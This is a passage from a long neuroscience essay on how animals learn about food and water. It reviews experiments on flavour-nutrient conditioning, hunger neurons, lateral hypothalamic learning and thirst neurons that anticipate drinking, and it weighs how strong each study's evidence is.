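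A sweetener can increase hunger without increasing weight, because greater hunger adds weight only if it makes a person eat back more calories than the sweetener saved. The sugared drink in the Dutch trial contained about 100 kilocalories, so a child who was hungrier after the sugar-free version and ate 40 extra kilocalories later would still have consumed about 60 fewer that day. A two-hour imaging session cannot measure how much a person eats later in the day.

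Sweeteners might have a slower effect by teaching the brain that sweetness no longer predicts calories. But most people who use them also eat sugar, so sweetness would still predict some energy. Under the illustrative rule above, if someone alternated between 10 kilocalories and none, the prediction would eventually move between about 4 and 6 kilocalories.

None of these trials shows that sweeteners change the body weight that the brain defends. The children in the Dutch trial were still drinking their assigned drinks when the researchers compared their weights, and lower calorie intake is enough to explain the difference. If sweeteners had changed the defended weight, the difference should persist after both groups switched to the same drink, whereas a shrinking difference would mean that the drinks had changed only what the children consumed.

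## How animals learn to prefer flavours that bring calories

Booth's rats learned to eat less of a flavour that had come with many calories. Animals can also learn to prefer a flavour that comes with calories, a process psychologists call flavour–nutrient conditioning. Hunger neurons influence this learning, but the memory probably forms outside the hypothalamus.

### Pairing a flavour with calories

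In the standard experiment, researchers run a tube into the stomach of a rat or mouse and let the animal drink two flavoured solutions in separate sessions. Neither solution contains useful calories. When the animal licks one flavour, say cherry, a pump delivers sugar or fat to its stomach. When it licks the other, say grape, the pump delivers water. After several days the animal can drink both, and the researchers calculate its preference:

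preference = licks for the nutrient-paired flavour ÷ licks for both flavours

The infused sugar never touches the tongue, so a rise in preference must come from its effects in the gut or beyond. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a preprint revised in November 2025, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues found that six days of training with glucose raised mice's preference from 35 to 81 per cent. Getting used to the flavours does not explain such a change. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, six mice that received water with both flavours had a preference of 46 per cent both before and after training.

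Anthony Sclafani of Brooklyn College developed this kind of experiment in rats in the 1980s. His rats often took more than 90 per cent of their fluid from the nutrient-paired flavour, and the preference faded slowly after the infusions stopped. Learning can begin in the first session. Zukerman, Ackroff and Sclafani found that glucose infusions made mice drink faster within about 15 minutes (*Rapid post-oral stimulation of intake and flavor conditioning by glucose and fat in the mouse*, 2011). In the next session, the mice drank faster from the first minute, before new glucose could have had an effect.

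In their review *Learning of food preferences*, Berthoud, Morrison, Sclafani and colleagues (2021) report that hunger affects how strongly nutrients reinforce a flavour, but that even sated animals can learn. They also rule out stomach stretching as the signal for this learning, because a full stomach stretches whether or not its contents are nutritious.

Mice can learn to prefer sugar even when they can't taste its sweetness. The review *Dietary sugars* describes a 2008 study by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues of mice that lacked *Trpm5*, a gene needed to taste sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer sucrose, and drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum. Dopamine is a transmitter involved in much of the brain's learning from rewards.

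### Weaker results in people

People may learn in the same way, but the evidence is modest and mixed. Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, discuss earlier experiments with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate with very little taste. Adding 112.5 kilocalories of it to a flavoured drink made people like the flavour slightly more, but larger and smaller doses had no effect. People can detect maltodextrin by its texture, so these experiments may not have isolated its effects in the gut.

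Ribeiro and her co-workers used a thickener to hide the difference in texture between higher- and lower-calorie yoghurts, and checked that volunteers could not tell them apart. Another 52 healthy volunteers then ate yoghurt at home for four days, alternating between a flavour with 102 added kilocalories and one with 1.8. Afterwards they ate proportionally more of the higher-calorie flavour but did not rate it as more pleasant, so they may have learned to eat more of it without coming to like it more.

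The increase came from the 28 people who had at first eaten no more of that flavour than of the other. Some of it may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually low measurement tends to be followed by a more typical one. Ribeiro and colleagues argue against this because preference did not fall in the 24 people who had started high. But conditioning could have raised preference in those people by as much as regression lowered it. The average for all 52 is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned the flavours at random.

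In a follow-up with 61 people, some awaiting or recovering from weight-loss surgery, the researchers added the calories to whichever flavour each person had eaten less of. Preference for that flavour rose, with no significant difference between the patients and healthy volunteers. Some rise was likely even without learning, because the researchers had picked the flavour each person initially ate less of.

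### From the intestine to the amygdala

The main intestinal sensor for sugar is SGLT1, the transporter through which glucose also lowers AgRP activity. Mice without *Trpm5* learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, which SGLT1 does not carry. However, SGLT1 may not fully explain the preference for glucose. In the sugar metabolism experiment, mice came to prefer a flavour paired with ordinary glucose over one paired with a form of glucose that activates SGLT1 but cannot serve as fuel. The sensors for fat are less certain, but probably include the fatty-acid receptors GPR40 and GPR120.

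Much of the signal travels through the vagus nerve. Older experiments could not show which fibres mattered, because cutting the nerve severs fibres to and from many organs. Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, used light to activate only the vagal sensory neurons that serve the gut. Mice worked to receive the light, and learned to prefer flavours and places paired with it. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, traced the sugar signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, where the vagus enters the brainstem. When they silenced the cells there that respond to sugar, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar to an artificial sweetener.

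Grove's group traced the signal further, to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. Silencing these neurons throughout training stopped mice from learning which flavour came with glucose. The same mice could still learn to avoid a flavour that made them ill, and they ate familiar foods normally.

Only a small proportion of the dopamine neurons responded to nutrients in the stomach. Many of these responsive neurons send axons to the basolateral amygdala, a region known for linking cues to rewards and dangers. Nutrients triggered dopamine release mainly in the front part of this region, and more on the left side than on the right. Brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake or glucose also showed the main response on the left.

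Grove and colleagues tested whether this dopamine can produce a preference without nutrients. They gave mice two calorie-free flavours and used a laser to activate the dopamine axons in the front of the basolateral amygdala 20 seconds after the mice drank one of them. The mice came to prefer that flavour. They did not eat more during the stimulation or work to receive it, so the dopamine seems to help mice learn the value of a flavour without being rewarding on its own.

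This conflicts with the older view that flavour–nutrient learning depends on dopamine in the striatum. Grove's group found no dopamine release there when nutrients went straight into the stomach, and stimulating dopamine axons in the striatum did not create a preference. De Araujo's mice did release dopamine in the striatum, but they were drinking, so mouth sensations other than sweetness could have contributed.

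The two groups also got different results for the vagus nerves. In Han's experiment, only the right nerve produced reward, whereas Grove's group found that cutting either nerve halved the dopamine response in the amygdala. Both findings could be correct, because Han's group measured dopamine from another midbrain region, the substantia nigra.

### Linking a flavour to a delayed effect

An animal may taste several things before its gut has digested any of them, so its brain has to work out which flavour to link with the effects that follow. For nutrients, the delay is short. Dopamine in the amygdala began to rise 48 seconds after a liquid meal entered the stomach, and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. A mouse that is still drinking would therefore taste the flavour while its dopamine was rising.

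Signals from taste and from nutrients in the gut reach the same cells in the front of the basolateral amygdala. When Grove's group imaged neurons there, 58 per cent became more active within seconds of the mouse tasting sucrose. Sucrose delivered to the stomach also activated neurons in this region, but slowly. Over a single session, the response to the taste of sucralose shrank while the response to sucrose held steady, as expected if calories preserve the response to a taste. In a pilot experiment, mice did not learn when the researchers separated the flavour from the nutrients in time, which suggests that the two signals must overlap.

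Animals can learn to avoid a food that makes them ill hours later, so learning about poison cannot depend on the flavour and the illness overlapping in time. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium chloride 30 minutes later to make them ill. Mice that had never tasted Kool-Aid avoided it afterwards, but mice that already knew it was safe did not.

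The researchers recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala during the drink, the illness and a memory test days later. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons. Almost all of these became less active when the mice stopped drinking, so the brain did not link the flavour to the later illness by keeping them firing. When illness began, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again.

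A group of brainstem cells called CGRP neurons caused this reactivation. Stimulating them with light half an hour after the drink reactivated the flavour neurons and produced an aversion, even without lithium chloride. Without CGRP neurons, illness no longer activated the flavour neurons more than other neurons, and the mice learned less well. The flavour neurons that CGRP stimulation reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour at the memory test. When a new flavour had no bad consequences, the response to it weakened instead.

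During the delay, something must mark the neurons that the flavour activated. Zimmerman and colleagues found that a new flavour raised the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while a familiar one hardly did. They suggest that the enzyme starts longer-lasting chemical changes that make those neurons easier to reactivate, but they did not show that these changes last half an hour or that learning depends on them. The CGRP neurons may also act earlier, since *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* found that silencing them only while mice drank the new flavour prevented the aversion.

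These findings all concern aversion. Zimmerman's group suggests that nutrients might reactivate recent flavours in the same way, but did not test this. Grove's pilot experiment suggests that they do not, or at least not after a long delay. Animals probably learn both aversions and preferences in the amygdala. The amygdala is part of the telencephalon, so Zimmerman's results are further evidence against Byrnes's guess that the brain stores taste aversions in the brainstem or hypothalamus.

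### What hunger neurons contribute

Nutrients in the gut lower AgRP neuron activity, and mice prefer flavours that accompany such a drop. Yet in *AgRP Neuron Activity Promotes Associations Between Sensory and Nutritive Signals*, Nyema, McKnight and colleagues (2023) used optogenetics to keep these neurons active during training, and the mice developed a stronger preference for the nutrient-paired flavour. One might have expected the stimulation to prevent flavour–nutrient learning, since it kept the neurons active.

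One possible reason is that hungrier mice drink more and so get more training. Schneps and Alhadeff's *The Role of AgRP Neurons in the Formation of a Flavor Preference* (2022), an early account of the project, reports that every 20 licks of one flavour triggered an infusion of about 0.4 kilocalories of glucose or fat. Stimulating the AgRP neurons made the mice lick more, and the extra preference disappeared when the researchers limited how much the mice could drink in training.

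In the full paper, this explanation held only for males. In females, stimulation strengthened the preference regardless of how much they drank. Nyema and colleagues interpret this as an increase in the flavour's reward value, which fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that mice came to prefer a calorie-free flavour when AgRP stimulation preceded it. In both sexes, animals seem able to learn that a flavour brings calories without a drop in AgRP neuron firing.

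Learning about places seems to work differently. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, the researchers repeated their training with no food present. They used light to stimulate the AgRP neurons of 13 fed mice for ten minutes in the home cage and ten more in the training setting, then turned the light off and left the mice there for another 20 minutes. After three sessions, the mice ate more breakfast cereal in that setting than in another familiar one. Silencing the neurons in fasted mice while they were in the setting, again without food, had the same effect.

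The earlier finding that mice did not learn under constant light comes from only seven mice with light-sensitive neurons. Eating a lot in a setting was not enough to produce this learning. Five mice given an activating drug ate heavily during training but showed no conditioned feeding later, probably because the drug kept AgRP activity high throughout each session.

| AgRP neurons during training | Calories? | Later behaviour |
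|---|---|---|
| Active while mice ate a flavoured gel | No | Avoided the flavour |
| Active before mice ate a flavoured gel, then released | No | Preferred the flavour |
| Active while mice drank a flavour | Yes, into the stomach | Preferred the flavour more strongly |
| Active at first in a particular setting, then released | No | Ate more in that setting |
| Active throughout the visit to a setting | No | No clear change |
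| Silenced in a setting while mice were hungry | No | Ate more in that setting |

Mice probably do not learn about places from hunger going away, because neuropeptide Y keeps them hungry for tens of minutes after AgRP stimulation ends. The researchers suggest that the mice may learn instead from the sudden end of GABA release, which is a much faster signal.

Animals therefore probably learn different things from a drop in AgRP activity than from nutrients in the gut. Grove's group points out that animals readily learn to lick a flavour for an infusion of nutrients, but not to press a lever for one. They learn to prefer a place paired with nutrients only if they also have something to taste. By contrast, the drop in AgRP activity changed how much mice ate in a place where they had tasted nothing. The relay that Berrios and colleagues studied, which lowers AgRP activity, also helps mice learn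 a task signalled by a sensory cue.

### A teaching signal or part of the memory

The context experiments are good evidence that AgRP neurons can supply a teaching signal. The laser acted on the whole population at once and carried no information about the room, so the brain must have got that information from elsewhere and combined it with the drop in activity.

AgRP neurons could still store part of the association at their own synapses. The researchers recorded from four mice trained with food and found that the cereal lowered AgRP activity less in the trained setting than in the other one. Nyema's group similarly found that AgRP activity tracks what a mouse has learned about a flavour. But neither group measured the neurons' synapses, so these learned responses could have come from changes in the neurons' inputs instead.

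Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that release melanin-concentrating hormone (MCH) are necessary for at least some learning about sugar. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, two control groups of mice that could not taste sweetness learned to prefer the side of the cage where they had drunk sucrose, with preferences of 70 and 79 per cent. Mice that also lacked MCH neurons stayed at 50 per cent. In *Hypothalamic melanin-concentrating hormone neurons integrate food-motivated appetitive and consummatory processes in rats*, activating these neurons promoted a preference for a flavour paired with glucose in the stomach. Here too, the experiments don't show whether the neurons pass the value of sugar on to the dopamine system or store something about it.

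The amygdala is the stronger candidate for storing learned flavour preferences. Its neurons receive both the taste and the nutrient signal, and silencing neurons in the front of the basolateral amygdala during training completely prevented the learning, though the memory could later be stored elsewhere.

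## Learning in the lateral hypothalamus

The lateral hypothalamus is the part of the hypothalamus most likely to store associations of its own, if any part does. Rats need certain inhibitory neurons there to learn that a sound predicts food. Researchers became interested in the region's role in learning partly because earlier work had shown that a learned signal can make an animal eat when it isn't hungry.

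### Eating without hunger

*Harvey P. Weingarten and Cue-Potentiated Feeding* (Perszyk and Small, 2023) describes a 1983 experiment in which Weingarten trained hungry rats with a buzzer and a light. Six times a day for 11 days, the buzzer and light came on for four and a half minutes, and the rats received evaporated milk in the last 30 seconds. A pure tone sounded between these meals and never came with milk. Weingarten then kept a bottle of the milk in the cage all day, so the rats were no longer hungry. When the buzzer and light came on, they still began to eat as quickly as they had during training. The tone did not have this effect, which psychologists call cue-potentiated feeding.

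According to the review *Food cue reactivity*, the signal increases eating only of the food used in training, so it does not seem to make an animal hungry in general. A place where animals have eaten a variety of foods, however, can have a broader effect.

Weingarten also compared days with and without the signal. The rats ate less after a signalled meal, so their total intake was almost identical on both kinds of day. Learning changed when they ate but apparently not how much energy they took in. But he tested only lean rats, and Perszyk and Small note that nobody has tested whether obese animals compensate the same way.

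### Disconnecting the amygdala

The basolateral amygdala, where dopamine helps mice learn flavour preferences, sends many axons to the lateral hypothalamus, mostly on the same side of the brain. Petrovich, Setlow and colleagues (2002), in *Amygdalo-Hypothalamic Circuit Allows Learned Cues to Override Satiety and Promote Eating*, used this arrangement to disconnect the two regions. In 14 rats, they used a toxin to destroy most of the basolateral amygdala on one side and most of the lateral hypothalamus on the other. Each rat kept one working copy of each region, but on opposite sides and without their main connection. Another 12 rats lost both regions on the same side, which left a connected pair on the other. A further 15 had surgery without the toxin.

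While hungry, all three groups of rats learned equally well that one of two ten-second sounds came just before two food pellets. The rats then had unlimited food for about a week. Before the test, the experimenters let them eat pellets for an hour at home and ten minutes in the test chamber, then gave them 50 fresh pellets and played one of the sounds ten times. The two comparison groups ate more during the food sound than during the other sound, but the disconnected rats ate the same amount during both. Yet the disconnected rats had eaten normally before the sounds began, and had gained as much weight as the others during the week of unlimited food.

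The rats with damage on one side had lost as much tissue as the disconnected rats, so the amount of damage cannot explain the difference. One amygdala and one lateral hypothalamus are enough for the sound to increase eating, if they can communicate. The experiment does not show which of them stores the memory, because disconnecting them would prevent the effect whichever one stored it.

The disconnected rats still went to the food cup when they heard the food sound, so they remembered what it meant. The lesions removed only the sound's effect on how much they ate when full. Petrovich and colleagues made the lesions before training. The review *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* points out that they therefore could not tell whether the lateral hypothalamus was needed for learning or only for acting on what the rats had learned.

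Later experiments identified more of the inputs. *Amygdalar and Prefrontal Pathways to the Lateral Hypothalamus* (Petrovich, Holland and Gallagher, 2005) found that the cue activated neurons in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex that send axons to the lateral hypothalamus. *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for an Appetitive Contextual Conditioned Stimulus* (Petrovich, Ross and colleagues, 2007) showed that a familiar feeding place made sated rats eat only if their medial prefrontal cortex was intact. The lateral hypothalamus therefore receives learned information from at least two other regions, in addition to anything it stores itself.

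### Silencing neurons while a sound plays

Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, separated learning from later behaviour by silencing neurons for seconds at a time. They used Cre to express halorhodopsin, a light-activated protein that silences neurons, in the lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons of rats. Control rats received the same laser light but not the protein.

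Hungry rats heard two ten-second sounds, one followed by two sucrose pellets and the other by nothing. The researchers measured how long each rat kept its nose in the food port during a sound, before any food came. In the first experiment, with 16 rats, the laser was on during every sound for 12 training sessions and went off before the food arrived. Rats whose neurons the laser silenced spent less time in the port during the food sound than controls did. They still responded less in a final test with no laser and no food, so the silencing had impaired their learning.

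In a second experiment, another 16 rats learned normally, and the laser silenced the neurons only in the final test. These rats also responded less than controls. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that the neurons store information about signals for food and later pass it on.

The effect was less specific than this conclusion suggests. In both final tests, rats with the light-sensitive protein responded less than control rats to both sounds, even the one that had never brought food, and the difference was not significantly larger for the food sound. The researchers argue that rats had learned to respond to the foodless sound by generalising from the other one. That is plausible, since control rats went to the port more during the foodless sound than when no sound played. But the second experiment would have given the same result if silencing had simply made the rats less inclined to approach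 the port during any sound.

A third experiment silenced only these neurons' axons in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. This time the rats learned more. Sharpe and colleagues explain the result with the idea that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. Under the correction rule used earlier for calories, with a fraction of 0.3, a rat that hears a sound before getting two pellets would predict 1.3 pellets after three trials. If the prediction never reached the dopamine neurons, they would signal an error of two pellets on every trial, and the rat would predict 1.8 pellets after three.

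With more trials and no correction at all, the prediction would rise above two pellets. The rats' behaviour showed little sign of this. When training continued without the laser, their response to the food sound levelled off and the controls caught up, so the laser may only have sped up learning.

### What the neurons do as animals learn

Sharpe and colleagues did not record from the neurons while the rats were learning, so evidence about how the neurons' activity changes comes from other laboratories. In *Visualizing hypothalamic network dynamics for appetitive and consummatory behaviors* (2015), Jennings and colleagues recorded from lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons in mice exploring an arena. As the mice gained experience, the neurons became more active in the part of the arena with food. Jennings and colleagues thought this activity reflected the drive to approach food, but Sharpe and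 colleagues argue that it could equally reflect learning where the food was.

In *Decoding neural circuits that control compulsive sucrose seeking* (2015), Nieh, Matthews and colleagues compared two groups of lateral hypothalamic neurons. Those that send axons to the ventral tegmental area responded when an animal performed a learned action to get a reward, whether or not the reward was available. Those that receive input from the ventral tegmental area responded to signals that predicted reward and when an expected reward was missing, so some of the lateral hypothalamus's responses to learned signals could come from the ventral tegmental area.

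### Earlier learning changes the neurons' role

In *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, Sharpe et al. (2021) asked whether learning about food changes what these neurons do afterwards. They silenced the neurons while rats learned that a signal predicted a mild electric shock, and measured fear by how much the rats froze. They also tested learning about pairs of neutral sounds.

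| What the rats were learning | Earlier experience | Effect of silencing the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A tone predicts a shock | None with food | None |
| A light predicts a shock | A tone had predicted food | Less fear of the light |
| A tone predicts a shock | A light had predicted food in a different chamber | Less fear of the tone |
| A tone predicts a shock | The same light, but without food | None |
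| One sound predicts another | One of the sounds had predicted food | Stronger learning |
| One sound predicts another | No signal had predicted food | Stronger learning |

The naive rats in the first experiment received a stronger shock than those in the second, which could have hidden an effect of silencing. The later comparison between rats with and without food training used the same shock for both groups, which avoided this problem. The groups were small, with four rats each in the first experiment and six in the later comparison.

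Learning about food had thus made the neurons necessary for learning about shocks. This is lasting plasticity, but the change may not be in the neurons themselves, because other regions could have begun to depend on them. Sharpe and her co-authors modelled the result by assuming that silencing the neurons blocked 70 per cent of what the rats would have learned about the signal. But they accept that the neurons might only influence fear learning that takes place in the amygdala.

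The results with neutral sounds favour that interpretation, because removing a memory store should weaken learning. The researchers propose that the neurons normally oppose learning about events with no direct value to the animal. In a related experiment, rats that had repeatedly heard a sound without consequence were slower to learn that it now predicted food, unless these neurons had been silenced during the earlier presentations.

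### Learning where to eat

Places influence eating through a pathway from the hippocampus to the lateral hypothalamus, described in *A dorsal hippocampus-prodynorphinergic dorsolateral septum-to-lateral hypothalamus circuit mediates contextual gating of feeding* (Goode, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The dorsal hippocampus, which helps animals distinguish one place from another, sends signals to neurons in the septum that make prodynorphin, the precursor of the opioid dynorphin. These neurons inhibit GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus.

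Qi and Ye's (2026) commentary on the work, *When memory shapes appetite*, reports that activating the septal neurons made mice eat less and freeze more. Silencing the neurons made mice eat more. These mice no longer associated a place with an earlier good feeding experience, and ate more even in an unfamiliar place, according to Mass General Brigham's news release *Researchers Identify Brain Circuit and Cells that Link Prior Experiences to Appetite*. Deleting the prodynorphin gene from these cells had similar effects.

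Septal activity fell when mice ate, and fell further in a place where they had eaten before. Qi and Ye compare this to opening a gate, because less inhibition would then reach the lateral hypothalamus. The same pathway might help explain why a sudden drop in AgRP activity in a particular setting made mice eat more there later. If the septal neurons already distinguish between places, the lateral hypothalamus could use that information without storing it.

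Other work from 2026 implicates different cells and connections:

- Raycraft, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Lateral hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone-expressing neurons*, found that the MCH neurons, which help mice learn the value of sugar, also contribute to eating in response to learned signals.
- In *Prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic outputs orchestrate cue-potentiated palatable food consumption via AMPKβ2 signaling*, a path from the prefrontal cortex to orexin neurons, another group in the lateral hypothalamus, controlled how much high-fat food mice ate in a place associated with it.
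- *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* found that silencing lateral hypothalamic inputs to part of the thalamus made some male rats approach the food dispenser less at a learned signal, without changing how much of the reward they ate.

### Is the memory stored there?

In the first experiment of 2017, rats whose neurons were silenced with a laser during training responded less at the test, even though the neurons were working again by then. The neurons must therefore contribute something during training that lasts after the laser is turned off. Receiving the memory from the amygdala or cortex and converting it into behaviour cannot be their only role, although it would explain why silencing them during the final test reduced the rats' response.

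Lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons could contribute by sending a signal that helps synapses elsewhere change. Sharpe and colleagues traced axons from these neurons to several regions, including the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, so the signal could take several routes. In a later experiment with the same kind of task, mice whose lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons had died still learned to distinguish the sound that predicted food from the one that didn't, but more slowly. If these neurons normally store the association, another region can apparently store it when they are gone.

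Silencing might also reduce the rats' desire for food. In *Control of food approach and eating by a GABAergic projection* (2020), stimulating lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons made sated mice pick up chow and eat it. The review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that activating these neurons makes mice chew even wood. A stronger memory of food can't easily explain that behavior.

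Sharpe and colleagues argue that the rats had not lost motivation, because they behaved normally when the pellets arrived. But the laser was off by then, so this behaviour does not show how much the rats had wanted food during the sound. Lower motivation could easily explain the second experiment. It explains the first less well, because motivation should have recovered by the laser-free test, though a rat that wanted food less during every training trial might also have learned less. It explains the shock experiments even less well, since fear does not depend on wanting food.

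Another problem is that animals can detect changes the laser causes in their brains. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use the silencing of their lateral hypothalamic GABA neurons as a signal in a task. The rats in the first experiment of 2017 might have linked food partly to the sensation of silencing, and so responded less to the sound alone. However, they also responded less during training, when the sound and the silencing occurred together.

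Silencing might also disrupt learning elsewhere by changing dopamine. Nieh, Vander Weele and colleagues (2016), in *Inhibitory Input from the Lateral Hypothalamus to the Ventral Tegmental Area*, found that GABA input from the lateral hypothalamus frees dopamine neurons from inhibition. Losing this input should therefore reduce dopamine, which could weaken learning. Yet rats learned more when Sharpe and colleagues silenced the axons in the ventral tegmental area, and less when they silenced the cell bodies, which also stops signals to those axons. Losing this connection alone therefore cannot explain the impairment.

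Dopamine could still be involved through the lateral habenula, which also receives axons from these neurons and can suppress dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues did not measure dopamine, so their explanation for the faster learning is uncertain. If the input normally increases dopamine activity, it is unclear why removing it during the sound would increase the error signal when food arrives.

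A more direct test would block the strengthening of synapses in the lateral hypothalamus during training without stopping its neurons from firing. The rats should learn less well if the memory depends on those synapses, but normally if the neurons only relay a memory or send a teaching signal. Researchers could also compare the synapses in brain slices after paired and unpaired training, as in the experiment proposed for the inputs to AgRP neurons. The 2017 slice recordings were made instead to confirm that light silenced the neurons and that their axons released GABA.

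The evidence is good that these neurons help rats learn about food, but local storage is only one explanation for how they do so.

### A mixed region outside the hunger sensors

The lateral hypothalamus contains neurons with very different functions. Sharpe and colleagues found that only about one per cent of the GABA neurons they targeted also made MCH, and even fewer made orexin. Glutamate neurons that project to the lateral habenula suppress sucrose consumption, whereas activating the GABA neurons increases consumption. Even among the GABA neurons, some seem to respond mainly when an animal seeks food and others when it eats. Inhibiting all the GABA neurons with a laser could therefore impair learning through one group and reduce appetite through another.

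The lateral hypothalamus lies downstream of the AgRP neurons that detect the body's need for energy. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* notes that GABA neurons in this region, unlike AgRP neurons, stay active while an animal approaches food and eats it. Learning there could therefore change how an animal acts on hunger without changing how AgRP neurons respond to its energy stores. Consistent with this, the disconnected rats lost the effect of a learned sound on eating but gained weight normally.

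Storing associations locally would still be a problem for Byrnes's theory, which assigns the hypothalamus to the Steering Subsystem. If the lateral hypothalamus held many separate associations in its own synapses, it would look like a learning algorithm by his tests. Byrnes could move the neurons responsible into the Learning Subsystem and keep the distinction between learning and steering, but the theory would then be less useful for predicting which parts of the brain learn.

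The 2017 experiments used only two sounds, and silencing reduced the response to both. Even proof that the lateral hypothalamus stores what is learned would not by itself show whether it holds something closer to a single running tally or to many separate associations.

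## Drinking before the body is dehydrated

Thirst is a useful comparison with hunger because an animal has less to learn about water than about food. It can learn how filling a food is only by eating it, whereas water has much the same effect every time. Even so, animals drink well before dehydration changes their blood. Much of this anticipation seems to be inborn, and the clearest evidence of learning concerns the hormone vasopressin rather than thirst itself.

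### Why thirst cannot wait for the blood

Dehydrated people drink their fill within 3 to 10 minutes, but their blood can take 15 to 50 minutes to return to its normal concentration, according to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* (Armstrong and Kavouras, 2019). Something must therefore stop them drinking before their blood recovers. If someone a litre short of water drank a quarter of a litre a minute for the 15 minutes their blood took to recover, they would drink 3.75 litres, which is 2.75 litres too much. By comparison, a well-hydrated person's body water normally varies by only about 0.17 litres from day to day in mild conditions.

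Eating, by contrast, makes the blood more concentrated, but only once the animal has begun to digest and absorb the food. Many animals do most of their drinking during meals, before this happens, so they can prevent a water shortage instead of having to correct one after each meal.

### Thirst neurons while a mouse drinks

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, used photometry to record the activity of excitatory neurons in the subfornical organ of mice. Biologists had thought this organ passively sensed the blood, partly because human brain scans had shown no rapid change there during drinking.

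The neurons did respond to the blood, becoming more active when injections raised its concentration or lowered its volume or pressure.

But the neurons also responded to drinking itself. When mice that had gone two days without water could drink again, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick. It levelled off whenever a mouse paused, and the mice stopped drinking when it was back at baseline. Most of the fall happened too fast to be caused by a change in the blood. In other mice, blood concentration had not changed five minutes after they regained access to water.

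The researchers then used light to silence the neurons in five thirsty mice. The mice stopped drinking and began again about two minutes after the light went off. A fall in these neurons' activity is therefore enough to end thirst, at least when the fall is as large as a laser can produce.

To find out what caused the natural fall in thirst neuron activity, the group gave thirsty mice an empty bottle. The mice licked it several hundred times, but their thirst neurons stayed active, so licking alone does not cause the fall. A strong salt solution, which makes dehydration worse, at first lowered activity as quickly as water did, but activity rose again after about a minute. The mouth and throat therefore seem to signal that fluid is arriving, while a slower signal depends on what the fluid contains.

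Colder water also lowered the neurons' activity more per lick, with the largest drop at 12 °C, a smaller one at 24 °C and the smallest at 36 °C. At every temperature, the mice drank until activity had returned to its baseline. Cold, dry metal in the mouth also lowered activity, but the same metal at room temperature did not. This effect of cold could explain why sucking ice relieves thirst so quickly, although it supplies little water.

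### A second check in the gut

Long before these recordings, physiologists had shown that drinking relieves thirst even if the water drains out of the oesophagus before it reaches the stomach. This relief is only temporary, so lasting relief must depend on water being detected further down.

Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, looked for that confirmation by putting fluids directly into the stomachs of four mice. Water lowered the activity of thirst neurons after an average of 105 seconds, and concentrated salt solution raised it. Across a range of salt concentrations, the change in activity was almost exactly proportional to the concentration. The response was over before the blood's concentration had measurably changed.

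Thirsty mice that had received water through the tube showed almost no interest in drinking when offered a bottle, even though the water had bypassed their mouths. When the researchers used light to keep the thirst neurons active during and after the infusion, the mice drank as usual. The gut signal must therefore reduce these neurons' activity to end thirst.

The gut signal also determines whether the effect of drinking lasts. Normally the neurons stay quiet when a mouse pauses while drinking water. When mice first received a small dose of concentrated salt in the stomach, activity fell while they drank water but rebounded as soon as they paused. The same dose injected into the body cavity did not have this effect. In mice that were not thirsty, salt in the stomach activated the thirst neurons but did not prompt drinking, which is evidence against the claim that activity in these neurons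 always means thirst.

Much of the signal travels through the vagus nerve, though gut hormones might also contribute. Cutting the nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the neurons' response to water and salt in the stomach.

Zimmerman and colleagues also imaged single neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, next to the subfornical organ. About a quarter of the thirst-promoting neurons there became less active when water entered the stomach. Concentrated blood had strongly activated most of these neurons, and drinking lowered their activity. A single cell can thus combine information from the mouth, gut and blood. The group suggests that such cells may help explain where the body's set points come from, but did not identify a value that the cells maintain.

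### Which parts look inborn

All of these experiments used mice that had drunk before, so they don't prove that the responses are inborn. But the responses don't look much like learned predictions either. Laboratory mice usually drink water at about room temperature, so they have little reason from experience to treat cold water as more hydrating, or to treat cold metal as water. Licking has come just before water thousands of times in a mouse's life, so it should be an excellent learned cue, yet licking an empty bottle had no effect.

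The group also tested learned cues directly. In seven training trials, three thirsty mice heard a short tone three seconds before a port opened and gave them water. At the end of training, the tone did not lower the activity of their thirst neurons. The sight of water that the mice could not reach did not lower it either. Hunger neurons, by contrast, become less active when a mouse merely sees food.

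Researchers could test whether the mouth signal involves learning by changing what drinking predicts. If mice drank salt solution for several weeks and received their water through a stomach tube, fluid in the mouth would no longer predict relief from thirst. The response to drinking should then shrink if it is learned, as the response to a calorie-free gel did in hungry mice, and persist if it is inborn.

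### How eating makes mice thirsty

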